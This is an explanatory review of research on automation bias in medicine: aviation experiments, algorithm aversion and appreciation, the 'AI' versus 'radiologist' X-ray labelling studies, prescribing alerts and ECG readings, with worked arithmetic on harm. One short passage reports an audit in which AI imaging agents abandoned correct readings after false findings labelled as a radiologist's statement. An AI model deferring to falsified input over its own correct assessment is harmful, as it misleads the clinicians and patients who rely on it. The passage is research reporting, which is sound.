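# Does trust in computers make flawed automated medical advice more harmful than equally flawed human advice?

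## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Automated medical advice is a recommendation about diagnosis or treatment that a computer produces and a person then decides whether to follow. The simplest systems apply fixed rules to warn a prescriber about an unsafe drug or turn a few measurements into a risk score. Others learn from examples to mark a suspicious patch on a scan or estimate the chance that a patient is developing sepsis. The newest are large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT, which are trained on text and answer in fluent prose. Both patients and doctors consult them. All of these systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person who reads the output and can overrule it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician in this role as "the final filter".

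A filter of this kind works only if the person notices when the computer is wrong. People may be worse at noticing a computer's mistakes than a colleague's, because they expect a computer to be right. If so, a program will do more harm than a human adviser with the same error rate, and a regulator who approves the program because it errs no more often than a doctor will overlook that added harm.

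The question combines three possibilities, each of which could be true without the others. People might follow wrong advice more often when a computer gives it. They might catch the mistake less often, even with the evidence against it in front of them. And a computer's mistake might reach more patients, since one program can serve many hospitals. Experiments can test the first two, which concern the psychology of whoever receives the advice. The third depends on how widely the advice is distributed, and could be true even if nobody trusted computers more than people.

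Following wrong advice and failing to catch a program's mistake are closely related, but a doctor can do one without the other. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose because a program recommended it has followed wrong advice. A doctor who overlooks a tumour because the program marked nothing on the scan has failed to catch the program's mistake without following any instruction.

### Automation bias

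The vocabulary for these failures comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied what happened to pilots as flight computers took over navigation and fault detection. *Automation bias*, a paper they wrote with colleagues, reports an experiment in which pilots from computerised cockpits flew simulated flights that gave them opportunities for automation-related errors. It describes the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. The bias leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

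*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows both. Eighty students flew a crude simulated aircraft, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges for 100 events that each required a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The aid stayed silent on six events, and on another six it gave a directive that contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could fail but the other instruments never would, so a glance at the instruments would have exposed every fault. On average, these students still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and they followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

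The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. People can evidently doubt a machine and still follow its errors, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what they do.

In another of Skitka's studies, seventy students imagined an engine fire in which the flight computer indicated one engine and the gauges indicated the other. This time the experimenter told them how reliable each source was. The students followed the more reliable source and, on average, did not favour the computer. Skitka took this as evidence that people make commission errors because they never look at the other evidence, rather than because they look at it and discount it. In a further experiment, students warned about both kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84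 after ordinary training, but they made just as many omission errors. Alberdi et al. (2009), who reviewed this literature alongside a case study from health care, objected to the word "over-reliance" for much the same reason, saying that it suggests a single cause that training can cure when several mechanisms may be at work.

Medical writers have adopted the concept with little change. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirmation, an effect reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. It also describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch the errors of a system that has generally been reliable, particularly when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

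However, none of Skitka's experiments included a human adviser. The students without the aid received no directives, so they could not obey a wrong one. The results don't show whether they would have obeyed a co-pilot who gave the same six wrong directives, though they might well have. Anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees influences their final judgement, occurs whatever the source of that answer, so a confident colleague can anchor a doctor just as a program can. The aviation work shows that an imperfect aid causes errors that people without it do not make, but it cannot show that people make those errors because the aid is a computer.

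### Aversion and appreciation

A separate line of research does compare automated and human advice, mostly on forecasts and estimates, and some of its best-known results suggest that people trust computers less. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well applicants to a business school had done there. Participants first saw how a statistical model had performed on 15 applicants, how their own predictions had performed, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. Those who had seen the model's results, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform them. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster after the same mistake.

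Algorithm aversion has since acquired a broader meaning: giving a computer's advice less weight than the same advice from a person. The opposite tendency, giving it more weight, is algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. In their first experiment 202 people guessed a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everybody saw the same figure, 163 pounds. Only the source label differed, that is, what the participant learned about who or what had produced the advice: for some it came from an algorithm, for others from earlier participants. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

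weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 143, reads advice that says 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for the people's.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, participants who had *not* seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster. Aversion set in after participants saw the model make errors. A doctor who seldom learns which of a program's recommendations were wrong has little reason to lose confidence in it this way. However, Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who make forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate, so doctors may not respond to such advice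 as online survey participants do.

In medicine, the pooled evidence leans, if anything, towards aversion to AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found appreciation when people think AI is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Otherwise it found aversion, with a larger effect (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), an account of the same work, illustrates this aversion with patients, who often prefer a human doctor to judge a skin lesion even when the AI is more accurate. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pooled 440 results on consumers, found a milder average aversion of −0.21 and stressed how much it varies with context.

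Averages like these combine several kinds of response, and preferring a doctor in principle differs from overruling a program in practice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* distinguishes bystanders, who rate a piece of advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. Even decision-makers' behaviour only partly answers the medical question. The photograph experiment measured deference, which means following advice whether it is right or wrong. Deferring to good advice is not a fault, and the advice in that experiment was one pound off the correct answer, so giving it more weight made people's estimates more accurate.

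### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether trust in computers makes flawed advice more harmful, a study has to compare a computer and a human who are wrong equally often, on the same cases, and with equally serious errors. A missed fracture is easier to catch when it is obvious than when it is faint, so a reader may catch more of one adviser's errors without distrusting that adviser more. Challen and colleagues note that dermatologists err on the side of caution with doubtful moles, which lowers their apparent accuracy but makes their typical mistake a false alarm. A program trained for accuracy alone may err just as often but miss more cancers, and it would then do more harm than the dermatologists even if everyone trusted both equally.

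Actual doctors and actual programs are almost never equally flawed in this sense, so an experimenter has to make their advice equally flawed. The cleanest way is to write the wrong advice once and vary only the source label, for instance by showing radiologists the same mistaken reading labelled as the work of "AI" or of a "radiologist". The labels should be assigned at random. Keeping the wording identical, however, removes a real difference between people and programs. A colleague who is unsure may hesitate, whereas some programs, as Challen and colleagues warn, go on making confident predictions about cases unlike any in their training data. They are then badly calibrated, where calibration is the match between stated or felt confidence and actual accuracy. Removing this difference is right if the question is about trust in computers as such, but the result may understate the danger of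 a particular program.

Comparing advice labeled as human with advice labeled as automated is not enough to measure how much harm the advice does. If doctors reach the wrong diagnosis in 40% of cases after wrong advice from either source, the sources are equally bad, but the cases may be so hard that doctors would have misdiagnosed 40% of them anyway. The experiment therefore needs to measure how well people do on the same cases with no advice. It should also include cases where the advice is right, because a label that makes people accept errors may also make them accept corrections.

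*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) used a similar design with lay people. Participants dated paintings, identified American cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm in online posts and guessed incomes from census data. They answered each item before and after seeing advice that was labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, and which they believed was 80% accurate. They were more likely to change their answers after advice labelled AI on every task except sarcasm, where most of them thought people were better judges and the human label had more influence. When participants did change an answer, the label made little difference to the size of the change. The researchers report a similar pattern among dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a lesion.

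On paintings, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points when the advice was labelled as AI and by 7.1 points when it was labelled as human. On sarcasm, it rose by 3.3 points under both labels. Greater readiness to use the computer's advice on the paintings went with better answers, although roughly a quarter of that advice was wrong. However, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which made them look at the evidence. A clinic may not require this, so the result may not carry over if Skitka is right that people go wrong by never looking at the evidence.

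### The arithmetic

Whether extra deference helps or harms depends on how often the advice is wrong. Let *e* be the error rate. Let *G* be the gain in accuracy over the unaided baseline on cases where the advice is right, and *L* the loss on cases where it is wrong, both in percentage points. A fraction 1 − *e* of cases brings the gain and a fraction *e* brings the loss, so the average effect of having the adviser is

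net effect = (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*

With the same *e* for both advisers, the machine is the more harmful one only if

*e*(*L*_machine − *L*_human) > (1 − *e*)(*G*_machine − *G*_human)

The left side of the inequality is the extra damage from following the machine's errors, and the right side is the extra benefit from following its good advice. Comparing the two values of *L* is enough to tell whether a single wrong answer does more damage when a computer gives it, but choosing between advisers requires the whole inequality.

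In an invented example, a human adviser has *G* = 10 and *L* = 20, and a more trusted machine has *G* = 15 and *L* = 30. The last two columns count each point of loss three times, which might be appropriate if the mistakes that bad advice causes (such as missed cancers) are more serious than those that good advice prevents (such as needless biopsies).

| Error rate | Human | Machine | Human, loss × 3 | Machine, loss × 3 |
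|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | +7 | +10.5 | +3 | +4.5 |
| 1/7 | +5.7 | +8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/5 | +4 | +6 | −4 | −6 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −13.3 | −20 |
| 2/5 | −2 | −3 | −18 | −27 |

At an error rate of one in five, the machine is the better adviser, by 6 points to 4. The two are equal at one in three, and the machine is worse at two in five. With the extra weight on losses, they are equal at one in seven instead. Which adviser is more harmful may therefore depend on a judgement about severity, which no experiment on trust can supply.

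The machine's gain and loss are both one and a half times the human's, so its net effect is too, and the two advisers are equal only at the error rate where neither has any net effect. If deference rises by the same proportion for good and bad advice, the advice's net benefit or harm grows by that proportion. For the machine to be worse than the human when both are helpful overall, *L* must rise by a larger proportion than *G*. At an error rate of one in five, for example, a machine with *G* = 11 and *L* = 30 still helps by 2.8 points, but the human helps by 4. Users follow this machine a little more than the human when it is right and much more when it is wrong, so they are worse at telling good advice from bad. The claim that people catch a computer's errors less often is therefore the more important of the two psychological claims.

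In Skitka's flight experiment, the computer aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events. On the other 88, students with the aid responded correctly to 83.03 on average and students without it to 71.85, a gain of about 12.7 percentage points. For the twelve events where the aid was wrong, subtracting from the overall scores gives 5.64 correct responses with the aid and 11.83 without, a loss of about 52 percentage points. Across all 100 events, the aid produced a net gain of about 5 points, but this becomes a deficit of about 7 if the losses are counted three times. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, summarised a comparison of this kind by stating that participants without the computer outperformed those with it. That fits these figures if it refers to the events on which the aid failed, so the verdict on an aid can depend heavily on which events are scored.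 No human adviser gave the same twelve faulty prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether equally flawed human advice would have been less harmful.

One weakness of the formula is that *G* and *L* probably change when *e* does. If complacency grows with reliability, *L* will be larger for a system that is rarely wrong than for one that often is. If people see the errors, the reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues found may shrink both quantities. An experimenter who plants errors in two cases out of five, to collect enough of them in a short session, is therefore measuring how doctors respond to an adviser too unreliable for any hospital to keep. The measured loss may well be smaller than the loss the same doctors would suffer with a program that errs in one case out of fifty.

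## The same wrong advice labelled "AI" or "radiologist"

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) is the medical experiment that comes closest to a fair comparison. The researchers wrote diagnostic advice for eight chest X-rays, made some of it wrong, and told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Both groups worked at hospitals in the United States and Canada.

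The doctors all worked through the same eight cases online. Each case had an X-ray, a short clinical history, and advice that listed findings and named a primary diagnosis. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. The researchers randomly chose which two were wrong for each doctor, so the same X-ray came with correct advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others. They listed findings that would have supported each wrong diagnosis, and six other radiologists checked that the advice was plausible.

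The AI label introduced the adviser as CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the human label as Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both labels described the adviser's performance record as "on par with experts in the field", so they differed in the kind of adviser but not in its stated competence. Each doctor saw only one label, because a doctor who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit an opinion about AI.

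For each case, the doctors rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed with the findings in the advice, how useful those findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. They then accepted the proposed diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and gave their own. Unlike the lay participants in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, they did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so it could anchor them from the start.

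### What the doctors did and what they thought

Doctors were much less accurate after wrong advice than after correct advice, whichever label it carried. The gap was 40.1 percentage points for radiologists and 37.5 for the other physicians. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. The table shows how the doctors responded to the two wrong recommendations, with both labels combined. Its second and fourth rows are calculated from the shares that Gaube and colleagues report.

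| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Followed one | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Average share of wrong advice followed | 49.6% | 62.2% |

The researchers call doctors who followed both wrong recommendations "susceptible", and they looked for traits that would predict who these doctors were but found none. Two wrong recommendations per doctor are too few to identify a type. If every radiologist had the same 49.6% chance of following each one, 24.6% would follow both by chance and 25.4% would reject both. The actual shares are only about three percentage points higher, and the gap is about the same for the other physicians. The figures are therefore weak evidence that some doctors are gullible by nature, and better evidence that a typical radiologist accepts a plausible wrong reading about half the time.

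Doctors accepted some errors much more readily than others. Two cases involved the area behind the heart and the tips of the lungs, where radiologists often miss disease on chest X-rays. In both, doctors did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice. In another case, most doctors did fairly well whatever the advice.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label (p = 0.001), while the other physicians showed no significant difference. Logg and colleagues similarly found that professional forecasters give less weight to algorithms. But the radiologists followed CHEST-AI's advice about as often as Dr. Johnson's, just as Skitka's students underestimated their flight computer and still obeyed its errors. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings did not reflect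 what the radiologists really thought. Doctors in both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so many of them seem to have had some doubt about the bad advice without acting on it.

### How much weight the null result can carry

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The 265 doctors gave only 530 answers after wrong advice, about half under each label.

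In the statistical model of diagnostic accuracy among the non-radiologists, the coefficient for the source of the advice narrowly missed significance (0.31, p = 0.081). The article does not state which label the researchers coded as 1 and which as 0, so it is unclear whether this result hints that the AI label made wrong advice more dangerous.

In the model of the quality ratings, the coefficient for source is positive, and radiologists rated the human's advice higher, so "human" must be coded as 1. The coefficient for accuracy is negative, and doctors rated wrong advice lower, so "wrong" must also be 1. In the model of diagnoses, though, the coefficient for accuracy is positive. Either the researchers reversed the coding so that correct advice became 1, or they kept it and the model predicts mistakes rather than correct diagnoses.

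The coding of correct and wrong advice matters because the model lets the effect of the label differ between them, so the source coefficient describes only the advice coded 0. If "human" is still coded 1, the coefficient means that these physicians agreed a little more with that advice when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "radiologist". This is a finding about wrong advice if the researchers reversed the coding, and about correct advice if they kept it.

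The standard error, which measures the coefficient's uncertainty, suggests that the coding stayed the same. The 127 physicians gave 254 answers after wrong advice, and comparing two groups within 254 yes-or-no answers cannot give a standard error below about 0.25 on this scale. The reported standard error is 0.18, which fits the 762 answers the same physicians gave after correct advice. The near-significant coefficient is therefore probably about accepting correct advice, so it isn't evidence that the AI label makes errors more harmful.

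If so, the model's other coefficients give an estimate for wrong advice. Non-radiologists followed it about 5 percentage points more often when it was labelled AI, and radiologists about 1 point less often, each with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. Across all 265 doctors, the difference is about 2 points, give or take 8. These figures are rough because they treat each doctor's two answers as independent, but they rule out a label effect anywhere near the 40-point effect of the advice being right or wrong. An effect of 5 points remains quite possible. An experiment with a good chance of detecting it would need around 3,100 answers after wrong advice, six times as many as Gaube and colleagues collected.

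The experiment also did not measure how accurate participants were without advice. In the notation introduced earlier, accuracy is this baseline plus *G* after correct advice and the baseline minus *L* after wrong advice. Radiologists were right on about 90% of cases after correct advice and 50% after wrong advice, so *G* + *L* is about 40 points. If they would have been right on 85% of cases without advice, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 35 points and correct advice raised it by 5. If they would have been right on 60%, wrong advice lowered it by only 10 points and correct advice raised it by 30. The experiment therefore cannot show how much harm either adviser did, but the labels can still be compared because the baseline is the same for both and cancels out.

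Even the 50% in the table may overstate accuracy after wrong advice, because the researchers counted doctors as correct if they rejected the wrong diagnosis, whatever they put in its place. This is a reasonable measure of deference, but doctors who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another still misdiagnosed the case.

The setting was also unlike a hospital. Participants expected to spend 10 to 15 minutes on the whole task, were paid with entry into a raffle, and had no real patients at risk. More than two-thirds of the radiologists were under 35. Haste and inexperience might have made doctors accept more advice from both sources, which would leave less room for the label to affect their decisions.

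Using identical advice is the design's main strength, but it also creates a more basic limitation. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a short account of the study for other researchers, points out that doctors often consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and that the two then discuss it. A program may give its answer first and allow no discussion, which could lead a doctor to look for signs that confirm it. In the experiment, Dr. Johnson's advice was delivered in the same way. The null result therefore concerns the label on the advice, and real colleagues may still be less dangerous than real programs because of how and when they give their opinion.

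### The follow-up with correct advice

Two years later the researchers recruited another 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists for *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). They used the same cases and labels, but this time all the advice was correct. Each doctor saw half of the X-rays with arrows pointing to the abnormality and half without. They left two of the eight cases out of the analysis, one because the X-ray had no abnormality to mark and the other because of a technical fault.

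Since the advice was always right, doctors who agreed with it were scored as accurate. Doctors agreed more often when it carried the AI label (p = 0.007). On X-rays without arrows, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.1 times as high under the AI label as under the human label (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). With arrows the ratio was about 1.2, although the difference between the two ratios was not significant. Non-radiologists gained 4.2 percentage points from the AI label and radiologists 3.2, but neither gain was significant alone. The near-significant coefficient from 2021 is in the same direction, if it does describe correct advice.

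This is modest evidence of algorithm appreciation among doctors. Whether it means more harm depends on how the gain from accepting more correct advice compares with the loss from accepting more wrong advice. Suppose the AI label raises acceptance of correct advice by 3 to 4 points. If one recommendation in four is wrong, as in the 2021 experiment, and all mistakes count equally, this gain would offset a rise of 9 to 12 points in acceptance of wrong advice. The 2021 results make a rise much above 10 points unlikely. But if following a wrong recommendation counts three times as much as rejecting a correct one, the gain would offset a rise of only 3 to 4 points, and the 2021 results don't rule out a larger one.

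The AI label also made radiologists more confident in their diagnoses, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, without making them significantly more accurate. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may expect an AI to examine the image differently, perhaps using information a human reader lacks, and so treat its agreement as independent confirmation. If they are right, an AI's agreement might also make a radiologist more confident in a mistake, and a doctor who feels sure has less reason to order another scan or ask a colleague. The experiment could not test this because it contained no wrong advice.

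The radiologists' dislike of AI advice did not reappear in the follow-up. According to its abstract, physicians rated the AI's advice higher than the human's, but the label had no significant effect on ratings in the statistical model (p = 0.771). To explain the change, the researchers compared the ratings that doctors in the two experiments gave to correct advice without arrows. The AI's average rose from 4.96 in 2021, when doctors also saw it make mistakes, to 5.28 in the follow-up, when it made none. The human's average barely changed, from 5.28 to 5.26. The mistakes seem to have lowered the doctors' opinion of the AI's correct advice but not of Dr. Johnson's. However, the two experiments used separate samples of doctors, so something other than the mistakes might explain the difference.

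### Reputation and visible mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people forecasting students' performance responded more harshly to a machine's errors than to a person's. Madhavan (2005), in the doctoral thesis *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, found the same under certain conditions in a task closer to radiology. Participants screened airline luggage with advice from a person or an automated aid. The experimenter described the adviser as a novice or an expert, and the accuracy participants experienced was either high or low.

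Participants relied more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" human. But when an "expert" machine made errors, they relied on it significantly less than on an "expert" human, even though they said they trusted the automated aids more than the human advisers. The radiologists in the 2021 X-ray study had a lower opinion of the AI but relied on it equally, so neither group's stated trust was a good guide to its behaviour.

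If doctors respond as the luggage screeners did, a program presented as expert should become less dangerous than an equally flawed consultant once its users have caught it making mistakes. It should also become less useful, because they would reject some of its good advice. CHEST-AI had an expert's record, but its users had little opportunity to lose trust in it because they each saw two errors and failed to recognise them at least half the time. Practising doctors who seldom learn of a program's errors have similarly little opportunity to lose trust in it.

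Reputation also affects whether people use advice at all, as Vodrahalli and colleagues found with lay participants. The X-ray experiments removed most of this influence by design, giving CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson equal records. A hospital that introduces a program as more accurate than its own staff restores it, and the X-ray results don't show what doctors would then do with a wrong answer from the program.

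Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion, then saw advice and could revise their answer. All the advice came from a real image-reading model that was correct on 83.3% of the lesions, but it was labelled as AI advice for some dermatologists and human advice for others. Dermatologists who saw the AI label changed their answers about as often as those who saw the human label (29.7% and 29.8% of the time) and improved by about as much, from 67.6% to 74.0% correct with the AI label and from 67.9% to 74.2% with the human label.

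This experiment included the unaided baseline that the X-ray studies lacked, and it too found no effect of the label. However, its sample is far too small to rule out an effect. The published averages also combine good and bad advice, so if the label made dermatologists accept more of both, the benefit and harm could cancel out. The researchers add that the human adviser was a stranger, whereas a dermatologist would usually ask a known and trusted colleague. A label naming an unknown doctor cannot reproduce that trust, which could make a colleague's mistake harder to resist than a program's.

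Experiments outside medicine offer some support for the idea that bad advice misleads people whoever gives it. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) compared advice generated by a language model with equivalent human-written advice in a task that tested participants' honesty. Advice to be dishonest made participants more dishonest whether an AI or a person had written it, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. Participants knew that what the bad advice encouraged was wrong, so a failure to notice an error cannot explain why they followed it.

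### The shortage of replications

Few medical researchers have varied the source in this way. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published up to May 2025 and found 45 eligible studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen separated correct from incorrect AI advice. Only three compared clinicians' acceptance of AI and human advice. According to the review, clinicians in two of these three studies accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person, the opposite of what the 2023 X-ray experiment found for correct advice. With so few studies, one new experiment of adequate size could change the overall conclusion.

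In an August 2026 audit, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia gave false findings to AI agents that had read medical images correctly. The strongest model abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding was presented as a radiologist's statement, and in 1 of 13 when it was presented as a software tool's output. The format of the message also changed with the source, so the source alone may not explain the difference.

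More recent studies of clinicians have mostly measured how often they accept an AI's errors. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, a group made up mainly of nurses accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations, almost the same rate as the radiologists in 2021. They trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts its results with a 2025 experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on an AI's advice, and more on its correct answers than on its wrong ones. But even a high acceptance rate is evidence of extra harm only if the same clinicians would have rejected more of those recommendations from a colleague.

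## Prescribing alerts and computer-read heart tracings

Everyone in the X-ray experiments received advice, but several experiments on two older kinds of medical software compare wrong advice with no advice at all. Electronic prescribing systems warn doctors about unsafe drugs. Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines record the heart's electrical activity and print a suggested diagnosis with the tracing. A few studies of medical records also follow what happened to patients after a wrong reading. Like Skitka's flight experiments, however, this research doesn't include a human adviser who gives the same wrong advice.

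### Alerts on prescriptions

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees at Australian universities. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system, working from a short history and a list of requested medicines. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time to check a prescription or an alert.

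Each student had correct software in three scenarios, faulty software in three and no software in three. The correct software showed an alert only when the student prescribed the dangerous medicine. In each of its scenarios, the faulty software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. A student who saw an alert could remove the medicine, or override the alert and give a reason. The researchers told all the students beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told them to always check the drug reference.

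| | No software | Correct software | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Lyell and colleagues count every missed danger as an omission error, even when no software was running, so the increase in errors caused by the faulty software is the difference between the first and last columns. The faulty software raised omission errors by 28.7 percentage points and commission errors by 56.9. Correct software cut omission errors by 40.8 points and did not significantly change commission errors. Neither an interruption nor a longer, more detailed scenario noticeably changed these effects.

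The students therefore did worse with faulty software than with none, although they had the same drug reference in both conditions. When there was no software, the researchers told them so and advised them to use the reference to check for errors. When the software was running, many students seem to have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the prescription was safe. But the false alarm may also have contributed. A student who had just removed the medicine it named might have assumed that medicine was the scenario's only problem and stopped looking. Software that missed the danger without raising a false alarm might have caused fewer omission errors.

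The students also had trouble judging the alerts they did see. Without software, they dealt with 51% of the dangerous medicines and withheld 7% of the safe ones. When an alert appeared, those figures rose to 92% and 64%. False alerts changed their behaviour more than true ones did, partly because the students already caught half of the dangerous medicines without software and had less room to improve. Some also overrode correct alerts, explaining that the patient needed the medicine or usually took that dose.

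If both kinds of error count equally, correct software prevented about 43 errors per 100 scenarios and faulty software added about 86. The two effects would cancel out if the software failed in one scenario out of three. Most hospitals would presumably reject a system that failed that often, so on these figures alerts would prevent more errors than they cause. But the software in the experiment failed in half of the scenarios where it ran, and students might respond differently to a system that rarely fails.

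### Reliable software and rare failures

Lyell and colleagues, like Challen and colleagues, worry that reliable software makes its users complacent. Checking takes time, and it finds fewer mistakes when the software is more reliable. A doctor who checks 50 recommendations will find about ten mistakes if the program is wrong one time in five, but only about one if it is wrong one time in fifty. A doctor using the more reliable program therefore has less reason to keep checking and less practice at recognising mistakes.

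Persuading people to check more may not solve the problem. In experiments outside medicine, some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, which Lyell and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". They add that training people about automation bias, exposing them to failures and prompting them to verify the computer's output have all had little success.

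Yet total harm does not necessarily rise when users miss a larger share of the software's mistakes. The number of mistakes that get through is the number the software makes multiplied by the share that users miss. Suppose a program makes ten mistakes per 100 prescriptions and doctors miss half of them, so five get through. If a better version makes two mistakes and doctors miss 90% of them, 1.8 get through. The share missed cannot exceed 100%, which limits the harm from complacency. The students in the prescribing experiment already missed 77.8% of the dangerous medicines when the software failed. Even if complacency had made them miss every one, a program with a quarter fewer failures would have let fewer dangerous prescriptions through.

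This argument assumes that the remaining failures are no more serious than the old ones and that the hospital does not drop another safeguard, such as a pharmacist's review, because the software seems so good. It also leaves open whether complacency depends on the advice coming from a computer. A junior doctor may also stop checking a consultant who is nearly always right. If reliability alone makes people check less, a program and a consultant with the same error rate will produce the same complacency.

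### Wrong readings in experiments

ECG software offers a closer parallel to the X-ray studies, because the doctor and the computer interpret the same recording. *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reports an experiment in which 30 residents (doctors in hospital training) read one set of tracings with the computer's diagnosis and an equally difficult set without it. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) reports that in this experiment, a correct computer diagnosis raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%, while an incorrect one lowered it from 57% to 48%.

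Here *G* is 15 points and *L* is 9. If all mistakes count equally, the computer's diagnosis helps unless it is wrong on more than 62% of tracings. If losses count three times as much as gains, the limit falls to about 36%. Some ECG software may be close to that. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compares automatic readings of 526 patients' tracings with a detailed human analysis. More than a third of the automatic readings contained a false finding or missed a real one. Many of those mistakes may matter less than the ones in the experiment, so the comparison is rough.

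In a larger experiment, reported in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues tested 15 doctors training in cardiology and 15 training in other specialties. Each doctor read the same 100 tracings three times, at four-week intervals: once with no suggestion, once with a single suggested diagnosis that was wrong for half of the tracings, and once with four suggestions, one of them correct. The cardiology trainees accepted 30.7% of the wrong single suggestions and the others accepted 42.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups accepted nearly 90% of the correct ones.

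*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018), which apparently analyses the same 9,000 readings, reports that a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.20% among the cardiology trainees and 58.95% among the others. The abstract doesn't say what these falls are measured from. They make more sense as relative falls, or as the difference between accuracy after correct and after wrong suggestions, and in either case they overstate *L*. They are unlikely to be percentage-point losses from the unaided baseline, because both are larger than the share of wrong suggestions that the doctors accepted. For losses that large, the suggestions must also have caused many errors in readings where the doctor rejected them.

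The trainees were less confident when the suggestion was wrong, even when they rejected it and gave the right diagnosis. Doctors in the X-ray experiment were similarly uneasy about their wrong answers. Novotny and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher with four suggestions than with none, and they propose that ECG machines print several so that no single diagnosis anchors the reader. However, the doctors always saw the four suggestions in the last round, after two rounds of practice, and the correct diagnosis was always among them, which real software can't guarantee.

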